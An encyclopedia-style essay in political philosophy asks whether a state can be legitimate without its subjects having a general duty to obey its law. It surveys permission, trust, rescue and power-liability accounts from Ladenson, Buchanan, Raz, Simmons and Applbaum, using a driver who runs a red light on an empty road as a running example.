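# Legitimacy without a duty to obey the law

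## What does it mean to say a state is legitimate but need not be obeyed?

Political legitimacy is a state's moral right to rule the people who live under it. Philosophers long assumed that if a state has this right, its subjects have a moral duty to obey its law. Since about 1980 a number of political and legal philosophers have denied this. They hold that a state may have the right to make laws, police them and punish people who break them, even if its subjects have no general duty to obey them. The question matters because many philosophers now doubt that any such general duty exists. If legitimacy depends on that duty, their doubt is also a reason to doubt that any government is legitimate.

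A driver comes to a red light in the middle of the night, sees that nobody is near, and drives through without harming anyone. A police officer parked farther on signals her to stop. Some weeks later a court fines her, and she could escape the fine by sending in a forged document. She has four ways to go against the state: driving through the light, ignoring the officer's signal, not paying the fine, and sending in the forgery. Someone who believes in a duty to obey will say that all four acts would wrong the state, though perhaps driving through the light would do so only slightly. Someone who thinks she owes the state nothing will say that none would, even if forgery is wrong for other reasons. Much of the debate is about whether one can consistently hold that some of these acts would wrong the state and others would not.

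"Legitimate" is a moral term here, but it can also be descriptive. For the sociologist Max Weber, whose account opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, so a survey could settle whether it is legitimate. If the driver and all her neighbours think the court had every right to fine her, the court has legitimacy in Weber's sense, whether or not it actually had that right. Legitimacy also differs from justice, at least for John Rawls, who thought that it is a weaker standard and that a legitimate institution can be unjust. So if the driver shows that her fine is unfairly high, she has not shown that the court had no right to impose it.

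### The duty to obey

The duty in dispute, which philosophers also call political obligation, is narrower than the phrase "obeying the law" suggests. Klosko's *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* defines it as a moral requirement to obey the laws of one's own country because they are the law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) treats the duty to obey the law as general. It covers every legal obligation and everyone from whom the law requires compliance, provided that the state meets some threshold of justice. This generality makes the duty easy to attack, because a sceptic needs to show only that it fails for a fairly central group of laws. The sceptic can still accept that some people ought to obey some laws, which was never in contention, as the Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz remarks in *The Obligation to Obey* (1985).

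The duty is also prima facie, meaning that it is real but other reasons can outweigh it. Klosko (1990), in *The Moral Force of Political Obligations*, uses promises as the model. A promise creates an obligation even when something more urgent makes it right to break the promise. If the driver had a bleeding passenger, a believer in the duty could say that she was right to drive on even though she had a duty to stop.

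Lastly, it is content-independent: it holds because of where a rule comes from, whatever the merits of the rule. Promises help again. A man who promises to mow his neighbour's lawn has to mow it because he promised, and a dozen equally useful chores that he never promised to do put him under no such obligation. Robert Paul Wolff, an American philosopher and anarchist, described obedience to a person in the same spirit, as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it." (Some philosophers doubt that the duty must have this feature. Most of the literature assumes it, as does *Content-Independence of Political Obligation*.)

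This last mark explains why the example uses an empty road. People usually have several reasons to stop at a red light. Other cars are coming, or there is a camera, or everyone is safer when drivers follow one convention. None of these is a reason to obey in the strict sense, since each depends on what stopping would achieve. Without traffic or an apparent risk of a fine, almost nothing is left except the fact that the law requires the driver to stop. If that fact has moral force of its own, we should be able to see it in this case.

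### Claim-rights, liberties and powers

A "right to rule" is hard to define partly because "right" has several meanings. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished them, and philosophers now apply his scheme to moral rights as well as legal ones. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), but "liberty" replaces that entry's term "privilege".

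To have a *claim-right* is to be owed a duty by someone else. The state has a claim-right that a resident pay her income tax if and only if she owes it to the state to pay. If she owes this and hides her income, she does something wrong and also wrongs the state.

A *liberty* is only the absence of a duty. The officer is at liberty to pull the driver over if he has no duty to leave her alone, but this implies nothing about what she must do. Two people walking on a beach can each be at liberty to pick up the same shell, and neither wrongs the other by taking it first. Similarly, the officer could be at liberty to stop the car while the driver is at liberty to keep going, unless she has some separate duty to pull over. This result strikes many people as odd when one of the parties is a police officer, and a good deal of later argument depends on it.

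A *power* is the ability to change someone's rights, duties or liberties by an act, and the person whose position the act can change has a *liability*, a word that implies no blame here. A court that fines the driver exercises a power, and she has the matching liability. The American constitution denies Congress the power to impose a duty on citizens to kneel before a cross every day, so citizens have what Hohfeld called an *immunity*.

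Everyone agrees that legislatures and courts have *legal* powers. The dispute is over whether they also have moral powers, so that the judge's sentence changes what the driver morally owes or what others may do to her. The sentence might give her a duty to pay, or it might only take away her claim that officials leave her bank account alone, without giving her a duty to do anything.

A duty to obey need not be a duty *to the state*. Allen Buchanan and David Copp have disputed whether a legitimate state holds a claim-right to obedience, and Simmons has defended the link between legitimacy and that right against them. Rawls's early view grounded obedience in fair play, and held that citizens owe it to one another as people who share the burdens of a common scheme. If he was right, the driver might do wrong at the red light without wronging the state.

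### Three claims that cannot all be true

In *Farewell to Political Obligation*, Zhu describes the traditional view that a legitimate state, whatever other rights it may have, must have a moral power to place its subjects under a content-independent duty to obey. Zhu borrows the term *strong legitimacy thesis* from the legal philosopher William Edmundson for the claim that a state is legitimate only if its subjects have such a duty. The thesis leaves open whether people might also have a duty to obey a state that lacks a right to rule them.

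Put next to two other claims, each with able defenders, it produces a contradiction:

- Some existing states are legitimate.
- A state is legitimate only if its subjects have a general duty to obey its law.
- No existing state has subjects with a general duty to obey its law.

Any two of these refute the one left over.

The denial of a general duty to obey the law would have surprised most theorists sixty years ago. Raz recalls that the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War revived interest in the question, and that many theorists then settled on the view that every citizen has a prima facie obligation to obey the law of a reasonably just state. They thought that denying the obligation meant denying that the state was just. Wolff rejected this view in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), arguing that a person cannot accept the state's authority and remain autonomous, because autonomy requires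 her to keep the final decision for herself. His argument has a well-known weakness, since promises also involve giving up some judgement and an anarchist society would need promises. Three later works were harder to dismiss because they argued that even a just state would lack a general claim on its citizens' obedience: M. B. E. Smith's article "Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?" (1973), A. John Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) and Raz's *The Authority of Law* (1979). Critics usually examined the traditional grounds for the duty, such as consent, gratitude and fairness, and found each of them inadequate. Zhu reports that by 1996 the philosopher Leslie Green could describe the doubt as a significant coalescence of opinion.

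Rejecting the proposed grounds for the duty one by one doesn't quite prove that there is no duty, since a new ground or some combination of the old ones might succeed. But Raz also has a more direct argument. The law against murder is a just law because murder is already wrong. A decent person refrains from murder for that reason, and Raz says he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrains out of obedience to the law. In this part of the law, a duty to obey seems to add nothing. Raz admits that the argument is overstated, because some laws do create moral obligations where none existed. But a *general* duty has to cover murder as well as parking, so he thinks that if there is no duty to obey the law against murder, there is no general duty. A defender of the duty could reply that a murderer breaches two duties and that nobody notices the smaller one, which is possible, but a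 duty that nobody could notice would have little importance.

*Philosophical anarchists* give up the claim that some states are legitimate. Simmons, the best-known example, accepts the strong legitimacy thesis, finds no general duty to obey, and concludes that no existing state has the right to rule, however decent it may be. On the version he favours, illegitimacy removes the moral presumption in favour of compliance but gives nobody a duty to oppose the state, let alone bring it down. The driver should still brake for pedestrians, but the court needs some justification for fining her other than a right to rule.

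Defenders of obligation reject the claim that there is no duty to obey the law, but a stop sign on an empty road, an example Smith used, is an awkward case for them. According to the 2012 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”*, he measured a duty's strength by asking whether an act that breaches only that duty is seriously wrong, and whether breaching it makes an already wrongful act seriously worse. Running the sign is at most a minor wrong, and murder is hardly worse for being illegal, so the duty, if it exists, is too weak to matter. Klosko discusses a similar case, with a red light, and concedes that the driver would face mild censure at most. He replies that political obligations vary in force. A woman who evades her income tax meets strong disapproval, even though a few thousand dollars make no perceptible difference to a federal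 budget of hundreds of billions.

The tax example shows that a breach can be serious without doing measurable harm, but it is less clear that the mere existence of the law explains why. Perhaps people condemn the tax evader because she leaves others to pay her share, while the driver puts no extra burden on anyone. If so, Klosko has preserved a duty to pay taxes but has given little reason to think the driver must stop at the light. Smith's test also has a problem, because someone who firmly believes in a duty to obey the law need not agree that running the stop sign is trivial.

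The remaining option is to reject the strong legitimacy thesis. Philosophers who do this are separators. Robert Ladenson holds that the core of legitimacy is a right to use force that amounts to a permission. Arthur Applbaum holds that legitimacy is a moral power that need not impose duties. Edmundson holds that subjects have a duty not to interfere with the administration of just laws. Zhu is also a separator, but he warns that separators must do more than describe legitimacy without a duty to obey. They must also either show a flaw in the traditional conception or answer the objections to their own.

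Raz is harder to classify. He insists that a right to rule entails a duty to obey, and since he finds no general duty to obey, he concludes that the law has no general authority. This conclusion resembles anarchism, but he also thinks that governments can do much of their work justly without authority, and that they do have authority over some people on some matters. So he keeps the strong legitimacy thesis and rejects the idea that a just state must have a right to rule everyone across the whole range of its laws.

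### A standing right to coerce

The separators must replace obedience with something more than an occasional good reason to use force. Zhu gives two examples. In the first, a state has the right to punish a captured terrorist, but his group credibly threatens to kill hundreds of people unless he goes free. All things considered, the state should release him, although it still has the right to punish him. In the second, a man is walking around a shopping centre like any other customer, and nobody has a right to lay hands on him. He then pulls out a knife and tries to stab people, and anyone present may disarm him.

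Strictly speaking, the bystander also has a liberty on Hohfeld's definition, since he no longer has a duty to keep his hands off the man. But this liberty arises from the emergency and ends with it, whereas a state's right to coerce is a *standing* one. The officer may pull the driver over even when she is not about to hit a child, and a passer-by who blocked her car to save a child would not gain a right to fine her.

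Even if the court has a standing right to collect the fine, it remains unsettled whether the driver has a duty to pay it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on legal authority presents a dilemma for anyone who reduces authority to liberties of this sort. If she has a duty to pay when the court requires it, then she has part of the duty to obey after all, though it applies to penalties instead of traffic lights. If she has no such duty, she may avoid paying if she can, and no legal official believes that.

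## Could legitimacy be only a permission to use force?

A philosopher who accepts that the driver may avoid paying her fine if she can could still hold that the court is legitimate, but would have to think that legitimacy is only a permission to use force. This is the simplest way to separate legitimacy from obedience. On this view, a legitimate state may stop, fine and imprison people where a private person would have a duty to leave them alone, but this permission does not settle whether those people must do what the state tells them.

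The permission view keeps one part of the ordinary idea of a right to rule. Simmons, in *Legitimacy and Authority*, describes this idea as a right to make law for the people in a jurisdiction and to coerce them into complying. Philosophers who hold the permission view accept that a state may make laws. But on their account a law only has to settle when officials will use force, and people may follow it for their own reasons.

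### Ladenson and Hobbes

Robert Ladenson proposed a view of this kind in his 1980 article "In Defense of a Hobbesian Conception of Law". Dagger, who defends the traditional link between authority and obedience, thinks Ladenson was probably the first to break it (*Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, 2018). Ladenson's model is self-defence. Someone attacked in the street may hit back, although hitting people is usually wrong. This right doesn't depend on an office or an institution, and it doesn't consist in anyone else owing them something. Ladenson calls it a *justification-right*.

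Governments also do things to people that would usually be wrong, such as locking them up. Ladenson argues that this is justified, and that the government has the right to rule, if it holds effectively uncontested power and the people it governs accept its use of that power. Its subjects have reason to be grateful for the security it gives them, and only the authorities may punish those who disturb the peace. Neither condition includes a duty to obey, so Ladenson concludes that there is "no neat logical connection" between the right to rule and the subjects' duties of allegiance and compliance.

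The idea that a right to punish can be a bare liberty comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that without a state everyone has a right to do whatever he thinks necessary to survive, including harming other people, and nobody has a duty to put up with it. People escape this condition by giving up most of that right, while the sovereign keeps his. So the sovereign already had the right to punish, rather than getting it from his subjects, and he can use it more effectively now that almost everyone else has given theirs up. Ristroph stresses in *Respect and Resistance in Punishment Theory* that Hobbes therefore thought that nobody consents to be punished, that punishment is an act of violence, and that the condemned person has a right to resist it even though the sovereign has a right to inflict it.

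Ladenson adopts only part of Hobbes's view. Hobbes also thought that subjects had bound themselves by covenant to obey, and Farris (2009), in *Authority, Philosophical Anarchism, and Legitimacy*, treats him as the classic source of the idea that a state's commands create duties. These two sides of Hobbes are hard to reconcile. According to a 1994 dissertation, *Hobbesian Political Authority and the Right of Resistance*, subjects are supposed to submit completely to the sovereign's judgement, but if they keep a right to resist, they must also keep some judgement of their own. Ladenson avoids this problem by leaving out the covenant.

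Ladenson also has to explain what he means by acceptance, and Dagger argues that neither of the obvious answers works. If accepting a government means consenting to it, or openly acknowledging its right to rule, then its subjects seem to have taken on an obligation, which brings back the duty to obey. If acceptance only means prudently submitting to overwhelming power, any sufficiently strong regime will have it. Raz had already objected that Ladenson's account makes every government that actually holds authority legitimate.

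Dagger doesn't consider a possibility in between. The driver may think that courts are right to fine people who run red lights, but not have promised anyone that she will pay. Yet her belief that the court's use of force is justified can hardly be what justifies it. Widespread belief of this kind gives the court legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense. So Ladenson needs something besides acceptance to justify the force.

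### What could justify the force?

Rolf Sartorius suggested in 1981 that government is a trust, with a right and a responsibility to act for the benefit of its citizens, but that they have no obligation in return to do what it requires. He compared it with parenthood. In each case somebody has to do a necessary job, and can do it only if the people who benefit usually comply. Sartorius left out a duty to obey because he thought it would be "a moral blank check", which the government could fill in more or less as it liked.

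Sartorius's account improves on Ladenson's in one respect, because it implies that a government that rules for its own benefit breaks its trust, however strong it is and however willingly people accept it. Dagger objects that neither comparison helps Sartorius. A client who hires someone to manage a fund has a duty to let him manage it, and children who are old enough to have duties ought to obey their parents. A government that is like a parent to its citizens can also answer every complaint by telling them that its actions are for their own good. That is an odd result for Sartorius, who worries about giving governments a blank cheque.

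Dagger seems right about parents. His point about trusts is weaker, because the client has made an agreement with the manager and the beneficiary of a trust typically hasn't made one with the trustee. A girl whose grandfather leaves money in trust for her never hired the trustee, and she has no duty to obey him. Most citizens are more like her than like the client. But trustees don't normally use force on beneficiaries. If a citizen says she would rather do without the government's help, Sartorius hasn't explained why it may help her anyway and make her pay for it.

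Christopher Wellman argues in "Toward a Liberal Theory of Political Obligation" (2001) that the state may coerce a person for the sake of other people. He acknowledges how serious this coercion is. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, a later book written with Simmons, he compares the state to a slave owner who holds a gun to her slaves' heads, and notes that it uses some of the money it takes from people to pay for coercing them further.

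Wellman's argument starts from rescue. If a man collapses in the street, a passer-by may take a stranger's car without asking and drive him to hospital, as long as there is no better way and the owner doesn't lose too much. In general, one may do what is necessary to save someone from serious peril if this doesn't burden others unreasonably. Wellman then adds two claims about the state, which Klosko summarises in his reply, *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*. Without the state, and especially without the rule of law, people would generally face the dangers of a Hobbesian state of nature. Only a state that coordinates people's behaviour and backs this with coercion can remove those dangers. So a state may coerce people as far as the rescue requires, including people who think they would manage well alone.

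The argument from rescue establishes only a permission. The passer-by may take the car, but this alone doesn't show that its owner had a duty to drive him to the hospital. Wellman does think that citizens have a duty to obey, but he bases it on a further principle of fairness, that each citizen should do a share of the work of rescuing the others. So although Zhu reasonably lists him among those who identify legitimacy with a liberty to coerce, he doesn't share their view of obedience. Someone who accepts the argument from rescue but rejects the one from fairness will accept that a state can be legitimate without its citizens having a duty to obey.

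The permission also covers only the force needed to protect people from peril, so it justifies police and courts more easily than public museums. Even traffic fines are a little awkward, since fining a driver who has endangered nobody doesn't rescue anyone. Wellman's defender would have to say that the police can't catch only the dangerous drivers, and that a system that sometimes fines harmless ones is still necessary. That is plausible for traffic policing, but the same argument might not work for every law.

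### Buchanan on legitimacy and authority

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) thinks that philosophers have confused three things. A government has *political legitimacy* if it is morally justified in wielding political power, by which he means trying to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing law in some jurisdiction. It has *political authority* if, in addition, its subjects owe it obedience, so that they wrong it when they disobey. It is *authoritative* if the mere fact that it has issued a rule can be a compelling reason to follow it. A good car mechanic, for example, is authoritative about brakes but has no right to wield power over anyone.

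According to Buchanan, a moral theory of political power must mainly explain when someone may wield it and when the people subject to it have good enough reason to comply. He argues that neither answer depends on whether those people owe the government obedience. The first is about what justifies those who impose the rules. The second is about people's reasons to comply, which may be that they fear punishment, that their religion tells them to, or that the law forbids something that is wrong anyway. They can also have weighty moral obligations to comply without owing them to the government. Since Buchanan also thinks that virtually no government has a right to be obeyed, he concludes that authority in this sense is "not of much consequence for political philosophy".

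He suspects that philosophers came to care about it because of consent theory. If people had really consented to their government, their consent would explain why it may rule them, why they owe it obedience, why its rules count as reasons, and why they should comply. Nothing else explains all of this, and philosophers may have come to expect every theory to do so. But no existing government has the consent of all or even most of its citizens, and politics seems to be largely about how to manage without consent.

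In place of consent, Buchanan sets three conditions. A government is legitimate if and only if it

- does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone over whom it wields power,
- respects those rights in the way it protects them, and
- did not come to power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government.

The argument for these conditions begins with a duty of justice, a limited obligation everyone has to help ensure that all persons have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. Buchanan derives this obligation from the principle that we should treat all persons with equal concern and respect. He then claims that nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling an obligation this basic. So a state that forces people to do their part does not violate their right to liberty.

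This applies easily to taxes that pay for courts, but less easily to the driver, since stopping at a light on an empty road does nothing for anyone's human rights. Buchanan would probably have to answer as Wellman would, by defending the practice of enforcing traffic law instead of the particular fine. There is another gap between his premises and his conclusion. The driver's lack of a right against being coerced for the sake of justice doesn't establish who may coerce her. Buchanan says explicitly that not just anyone may, so the three conditions have to determine who can.

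In *Political Authority, Practical Identity, and Binding Citizens*, Fox summarises Buchanan as arguing that it doesn't matter whether a state can create binding obligations for its citizens, so long as it is morally justified in wielding power. This is a little too strong, because Buchanan dismisses only the idea that citizens owe obedience to the *government*. He also holds that where democratic institutions are feasible, only a democratic government is legitimate, and that citizens of a democracy owe it to one another to comply. His definition of legitimacy therefore doesn't include a duty to obey, but under a democratic government the driver may still owe such a duty to her neighbours.

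### Locking people up without ruling them

Raz thinks that being justified in using force does not give someone authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines locking up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public. He would be justified, but he would have no more authority over them than over mad dogs. As Dagger explains, Raz thinks that exercising authority requires appealing to people to comply. Someone who has authority tells them what to do and claims that they are bound to do it. Locking people up doesn't require their compliance. So if a right to rule is a right to exercise authority, a liberty to coerce is not enough for it.

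Buchanan could agree with almost all of this, since he distinguishes legitimacy from authority himself. He could add that the man with the key doesn't wield political power either. Suppose instead that a health board publishes rules about who has to stay at home and for how long, hears appeals, and stops frightened neighbours from locking up people on their own initiative. The board governs the carriers in a perfectly ordinary sense, and it may be as justified as Raz was. We can see this without first deciding whether the carriers have a duty to obey the board. (They have a duty not to infect people, but they had that before the board existed.)

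Raz could reply that the board does now appeal for compliance, because by telling the carriers to stay at home it claims that they are bound to. If they aren't, it makes a false claim whenever it issues a rule. Farris, who thinks that states wrong people by claiming to bind them, suggests that we should understand a state as claiming only that its directives, and the force that may back them, are morally permissible. A traffic code of that kind would resemble a price list, with a set charge for passing a red light, but actual codes require drivers to stop. Raz's example therefore doesn't refute the permission view, but its defenders have to say that legislators and judges regularly overstate what they are entitled to. This is uncomfortable, though anyone who doubts a general duty to obey, including Raz, already has to say something similar.

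### Why this state and not another?

Simmons objects that a good justification for having states doesn't connect any particular person with any particular state. He raised the point in 1979 against theories that base political obligation on a natural duty to support just institutions. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of an institute for the advancement of philosophy that makes a rule, announces that it will administer the rule, and tells everyone to comply. However good the rule is, it is hard to see why someone who never joined the institute should have to follow it. Simmons calls for an account that meets a *particularity requirement* by explaining what ties a person to one particular state.

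The objection also applies to permissions. Suppose the driver lives near a border, and police from the neighbouring country, who are as honest and careful as her own, cross over and fine her for running the same light. They too would be acting for people's benefit and protecting basic rights. If these facts justify force, it seems that either country may fine her. Yet most people would say that only her own country has any right to.

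The best reply appeals to necessity. If a lifeguard is already rescuing a swimmer, other people should keep out of the way, even if the swimmer has no special relationship with the lifeguard. Similarly, the neighbouring police have no permission to fine the driver because her own state already polices the roads, and a second force with its own rules would make them more dangerous. This fits Buchanan's definition of political power well, since only one government can have a monopoly in one place. Jeremy Waldron gives a related reply in defence of natural duties. He argues that some principles of justice apply only within a limited range, for instance among people who live side by side and would otherwise fight over the same resources. The Pomona notes suggest that Simmons would find this circular, because states create the principles they then offer to administer. But people can live near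 one another before there is any state, so the argument is less circular than it looks.

Necessity explains why the driver has one state rather than two, but it doesn't fully explain why she has this one. If an equally just neighbour had annexed her region and now governed it well, the argument from necessity would support the new government, since that government would be doing the job. Buchanan's third condition rules this out when the old government was legitimate, but it looks like an addition, because a duty to protect human rights doesn't obviously make it matter how a government that protects them came to power. Simmons would say that the new government lacks the consent of the people it governs. Someone who doesn't want to go that far needs another reason why history matters, such as the danger of encouraging invasions. Still, the objection is less serious here than it is for theories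 of obligation. A duty to support just institutions seems to apply to every just state in the world, while a permission to coerce people when necessary ends once another state is doing what is needed.

### What the driver may do in return

The state's liberty has a cost, because the driver may have liberties too. A blog post, *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, compares the situation to a boxing match. Each boxer may punch the other, and each may also block or dodge. The post concludes that citizens of a legitimate state might likewise be free to resist, even violently. (The cases it mainly discusses are ones of grave injustice, which makes this easier to accept.)

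On the bare permission view, the officer in the red-light case may stop the driver, and the court may fine her and have the money taken from her bank account. But she was at liberty to go through the light, ignore the officer's signal and hide her money. Even the forgery, whatever else is wrong with it, doesn't wrong the state. Someone who thinks that she owes the state nothing would therefore assess all four acts in much the same way. The only difference from Simmons's anarchism is that the officials have a standing permission to fine her.

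The boxing comparison is misleading about whether the driver may also push the officer away. Both boxers have agreed to let the other hit them, but the officer hasn't agreed to this. He keeps his claim against being hit even when the driver loses her claim against being stopped. So she may dodge him, but as long as he is acting within his permission, she needs some further justification for hurting him.

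On this view, arrest becomes a kind of chase in which neither side wrongs the other. If a suspect gets away, the police can regret it and keep looking for her, but they can't complain that she has wronged the state. A judge could add to her sentence to deter other people from running, but he couldn't truthfully tell her that she had a duty to stop when the officer signalled.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* accepts this result for some cases. An army may be justified in occupying a country to stop a third country's aggression, and the inhabitants may be justified in trying to escape its coercion. But the entry describes a society held together only in this way as a "pale shadow" of a political community, in which people obey merely to avoid punishment. Buchanan's distinction between his two questions shows that the claim about punishment is exaggerated. Even under an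 occupation, a driver will brake for a child because she doesn't want to kill him. But none of her reasons comes from the government's legitimacy, so when the road is empty, the fine may be her only reason to obey.

If legitimacy is only a permission to use force, it gives subjects no duty to obey, and how much that matters depends on the law. Little is lost if drivers may ignore red lights on empty roads. It would be worse if everyone could hide income or forge documents without wronging anybody, but a defender of the permission view can say that tax evaders wrong other taxpayers. Zhu accepts, in his own more elaborate account, that the state's liberty to enforce the law is compatible with its subjects' liberty to defy enforcement. Both views have difficulty with a subject who evades officials without harming or burdening anyone else. Anyone who thinks she still does wrong must appeal to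 something more than the state's liberty to use force, though perhaps less than a duty to obey.

### Law without a right to enforce it

Most philosophers who discuss these questions assume that if a government may make a law, it may use force to uphold it. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, denies this. He asks us to imagine a society of people who are committed to treating one another justly, reason well about morality and don't suffer from weakness of will. They still need rules about property, because more than one set of rules would be acceptable and everyone has to follow the same set. A deliberative body publishes a code and revises it when people raise objections, and a large majority follows it. Hughes argues that everyone now has a moral duty to follow the code unless there is a compelling reason to prefer another. It isn't enough that someone would do better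 under different rules. The code binds people partly because this body made it, so Hughes thinks it is law, even though nobody uses threats to enforce it.

He thinks governments in societies like ours may sometimes be entitled to coerce, but each law needs its own justification for enforcement. That justification depends on how many people would comply without threats, what enforcement would do, and whether enforcing the law is worth the risk to innocent people, since any system of coercion will injure some of them. So it is a mistake to argue, as libertarians often do, that a government may not make a law because it would be wrong to enforce it.

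This is the reverse of Ladenson's position, since Hughes keeps a duty to follow the law and drops the permission to use force. *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense* contains a simpler example, a "pacifist democracy" whose council everyone must obey although it may never coerce anyone. Hughes's view doesn't directly support legitimacy without a duty to obey, but it suggests that making law and enforcing it need separate justifications. Suppose nearly everyone in the driver's town stops at red lights anyway, and the police could catch the few who don't only by chasing them at high speed through residential streets. Hughes could say that the town was entitled to require her to stop at the light, but that the officer should let her go.

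## Can a state change people's moral position without placing them under a duty?

Until a court fines a driver, a clerk who had the money taken from the driver's bank account would be stealing it. Once the judge has pronounced sentence, the clerk may have it taken, because the driver has lost her claim to keep it. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, argues that legitimacy is a moral power to make changes of this sort, and that people can be subject to such a power without having a duty to obey. He calls this the *power-liability view*.

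The article defends only the conceptual possibility of the view. If Applbaum is right, someone can call a state legitimate and deny that its subjects must obey it without contradicting herself, even if she is wrong. Applbaum also thinks the view is correct, and his 2019 book, *Legitimacy: The Right to Rule in a Wanton World*, adds a moral theory about which governments have this power.

### From a law to a liability

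In *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom*, an earlier working paper, Applbaum argues that a state can change people's moral position without placing them under a moral duty. Suppose that a legitimate legislature enacts a traffic code that gives a driver an *institutional duty* to stop at red lights. This duty exists inside the legal system, much as a duty to get one's king out of check exists inside chess, and it isn't yet a moral duty. But the code still changes the driver's moral position by making her liable to enforcement. She no longer has a moral immunity against officials who impose the duty on her and fine her for breaching it.

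The legislature's legitimacy doesn't settle whether she also has a moral duty to stop. She has one if a child is on the crossing. She might have one for some other reason, such as fairness to other drivers, but on an empty road she may have no moral duty to stop.

Applbaum agrees with Raz that authority is more than a permission, since whoever exercises it changes other people's position. Raz thinks authorities do this by imposing duties, but Applbaum thinks this is only one of the ways. An authority can also take away someone's claims, or permit other people to do things to her that they couldn't do before. When a bankruptcy court cancels a debt, for example, the creditor loses her claim to the money and the debtor may keep it. The court has changed her position without using force on her or telling her to do anything.

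Bad laws show how lawmakers' authority differs from a mere permission. An umpire who wrongly calls a batter out ought not to have made that call, but the batter is out. Applbaum views lawmakers similarly. They ought not to enact an unjust law, and their authority to enact it would be an odd defense of it, but once they have enacted it, the people under it are liable to its enforcement. Those people can complain that the law is stupid or unfair, but not that it is an abuse of power, since this was the lawmakers' mistake to make. Someone who has only a permission and goes beyond it does wrong without changing other people's rights.

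Lawmakers are entitled to make only some mistakes. Applbaum thinks that a legitimate government must protect at least a short list of basic rights and must be connected closely enough with the people it rules. Even lawmakers who follow the best available procedure can fail to make legitimate law.

The red-light case seems to fit this view well. Lefkowitz, in *Legitimacy*, a review of the 2019 book, reports that Applbaum supports the view with "trifling" offences, such as driving five miles an hour above the speed limit. These seem to wrong nobody, but a driver caught speeding ought to accept the fine. Similarly, the driver who runs the red light on the empty road breaches an institutional duty but perhaps no moral one, and the officer may still stop her and the court may fine her.

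It is harder to explain why she should pay, since a mere liability to the fine, like the bare permission, would leave her free to hide her money. *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?* (Zhu 2012) quotes a passage from Applbaum's 2010 article which says that a legitimate authority also imposes a duty not to resist enforcement and punishment in certain ways. Sending the court a forged document looks like one of these ways, and ignoring the officer's signal might be another. Applbaum can therefore distinguish between acts that defenders of the permission view have to treat alike, but only because he adds this duty to the liability.

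### Is the duty part of the concept?

Applbaum wants the least demanding concept of legitimacy that is still useful. If "legitimate" meant "owed obedience", a person who thought that courts may fine drivers who had no duty to stop would be misusing a word rather than making a moral mistake. He thinks this dismisses her view too quickly, and that philosophers who want to link legitimacy with obedience should give a moral argument for the link. He suspects that the link seems built in because of an old theological idea that moral obligations exist only when God creates them by his commands. People who have given up the theology may still assume that a real commander's orders must create obligations.

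Lefkowitz offers a plainer explanation, which is that philosophers since Plato have described the right to rule as a claim to obedience because rulers said they had such a claim and many of their subjects apparently believed them. He may well be right about the history. But rulers can be mistaken about what they are owed, and someone who thinks they are mistaken needs a way to ask what rights they do have.

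### Breaking a law that the state may enforce

Suppose that a fairly elected city council forbids people to give away food in public parks. A woman who thinks this is cruel sets up a table, serves soup to whoever comes, and waits for the police. On Applbaum's view, she may be right to serve the soup, and the police may also be right to arrest her. Her liability permits the arrest but doesn't require it. Applbaum mainly uses this view to explain how civil disobedience can break the law and still express fidelity to it, as in Rawls's description of it as illegal, nonviolent protest that expresses fidelity to the law of a nearly just society.

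He thinks Raz cannot explain it. If legitimate authority entails an obligation to obey, and the woman was justified in disobeying, then the council seems to have had no legitimate authority to make this law. Respect for democratic authority then gives her no reason to stick to soup, though she may have other reasons not to slash the tyres of police cars. Applbaum concludes that Raz's account leaves no room for civil disobedience as a form of dissent midway between lawful protest and insurrection.

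Most defenders of the duty to obey can reply easily that the duty is only prima facie. The woman has a real duty to obey the council, but the needs of hungry people outweigh it, so she is justified even though the council keeps its authority. Lefkowitz suggests two more possibilities. People may owe it to a legitimate government either to obey the law or to engage in suitably restrained civil disobedience. Or officials may have authority over only some matters, even if they claim more, and that authority may not cover justified civil disobedience or trifling traffic offences.

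Neither of these suggestions deals well with the driver. She neither obeys the law nor protests against it, so Lefkowitz would have to give her a third option, to break the law in harmless ways, which would make the duty rather vague. If the state has no authority over trivial offences, he would also have to explain why the court may fine her for one. Applbaum can explain that, because on his view she can be liable to the fine even though she had no duty to stop.

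The view that there is a prima facie duty to obey is a stronger rival, and it leads to a slightly different judgement of the woman in the park. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes an explanation, and sometimes compensation. If the woman has breached a duty to the council, even an outweighed one, she presumably owes it something similar, whereas if she had no duty she owes it no explanation, though it may still fine her.

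Applbaum gives a reason to think that some dissenters are in this second position. A government may be tied closely enough to a minority's will and interests to rule it legitimately, but not closely enough for an unjust law to count as the minority's own decision. Members of the minority can then reasonably refuse to be part of a "we" that has supposedly chosen to injure itself. This is plausible, but it applies only to a fairly narrow range of injustices, because a mild one may leave the duty to obey in place and a severe one may end the government's legitimate rule over the minority.

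### Kosovo and the rule against intervention

Applbaum applies the same reasoning to states that break international law. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for ten weeks to drive its forces out of the province of Kosovo, where they were persecuting ethnic Albanians. An independent commission under Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, found that NATO had violated the Charter of the United Nations, but that its intervention was nevertheless legitimate. Applbaum points out that at most two of the following claims can be true:

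- It was morally permissible for NATO to intervene in order to prevent massive human rights violations in Kosovo.
- The international law that prohibited the intervention is legitimate.
- Legitimacy entails obligation.

He is surer of the first than of anything else in the paper, and he would give up the second if he had to. But he can keep both by giving up the third. International law could then be legitimate, and NATO's members could be liable to sanctions or censure for an attack that they were right to make.

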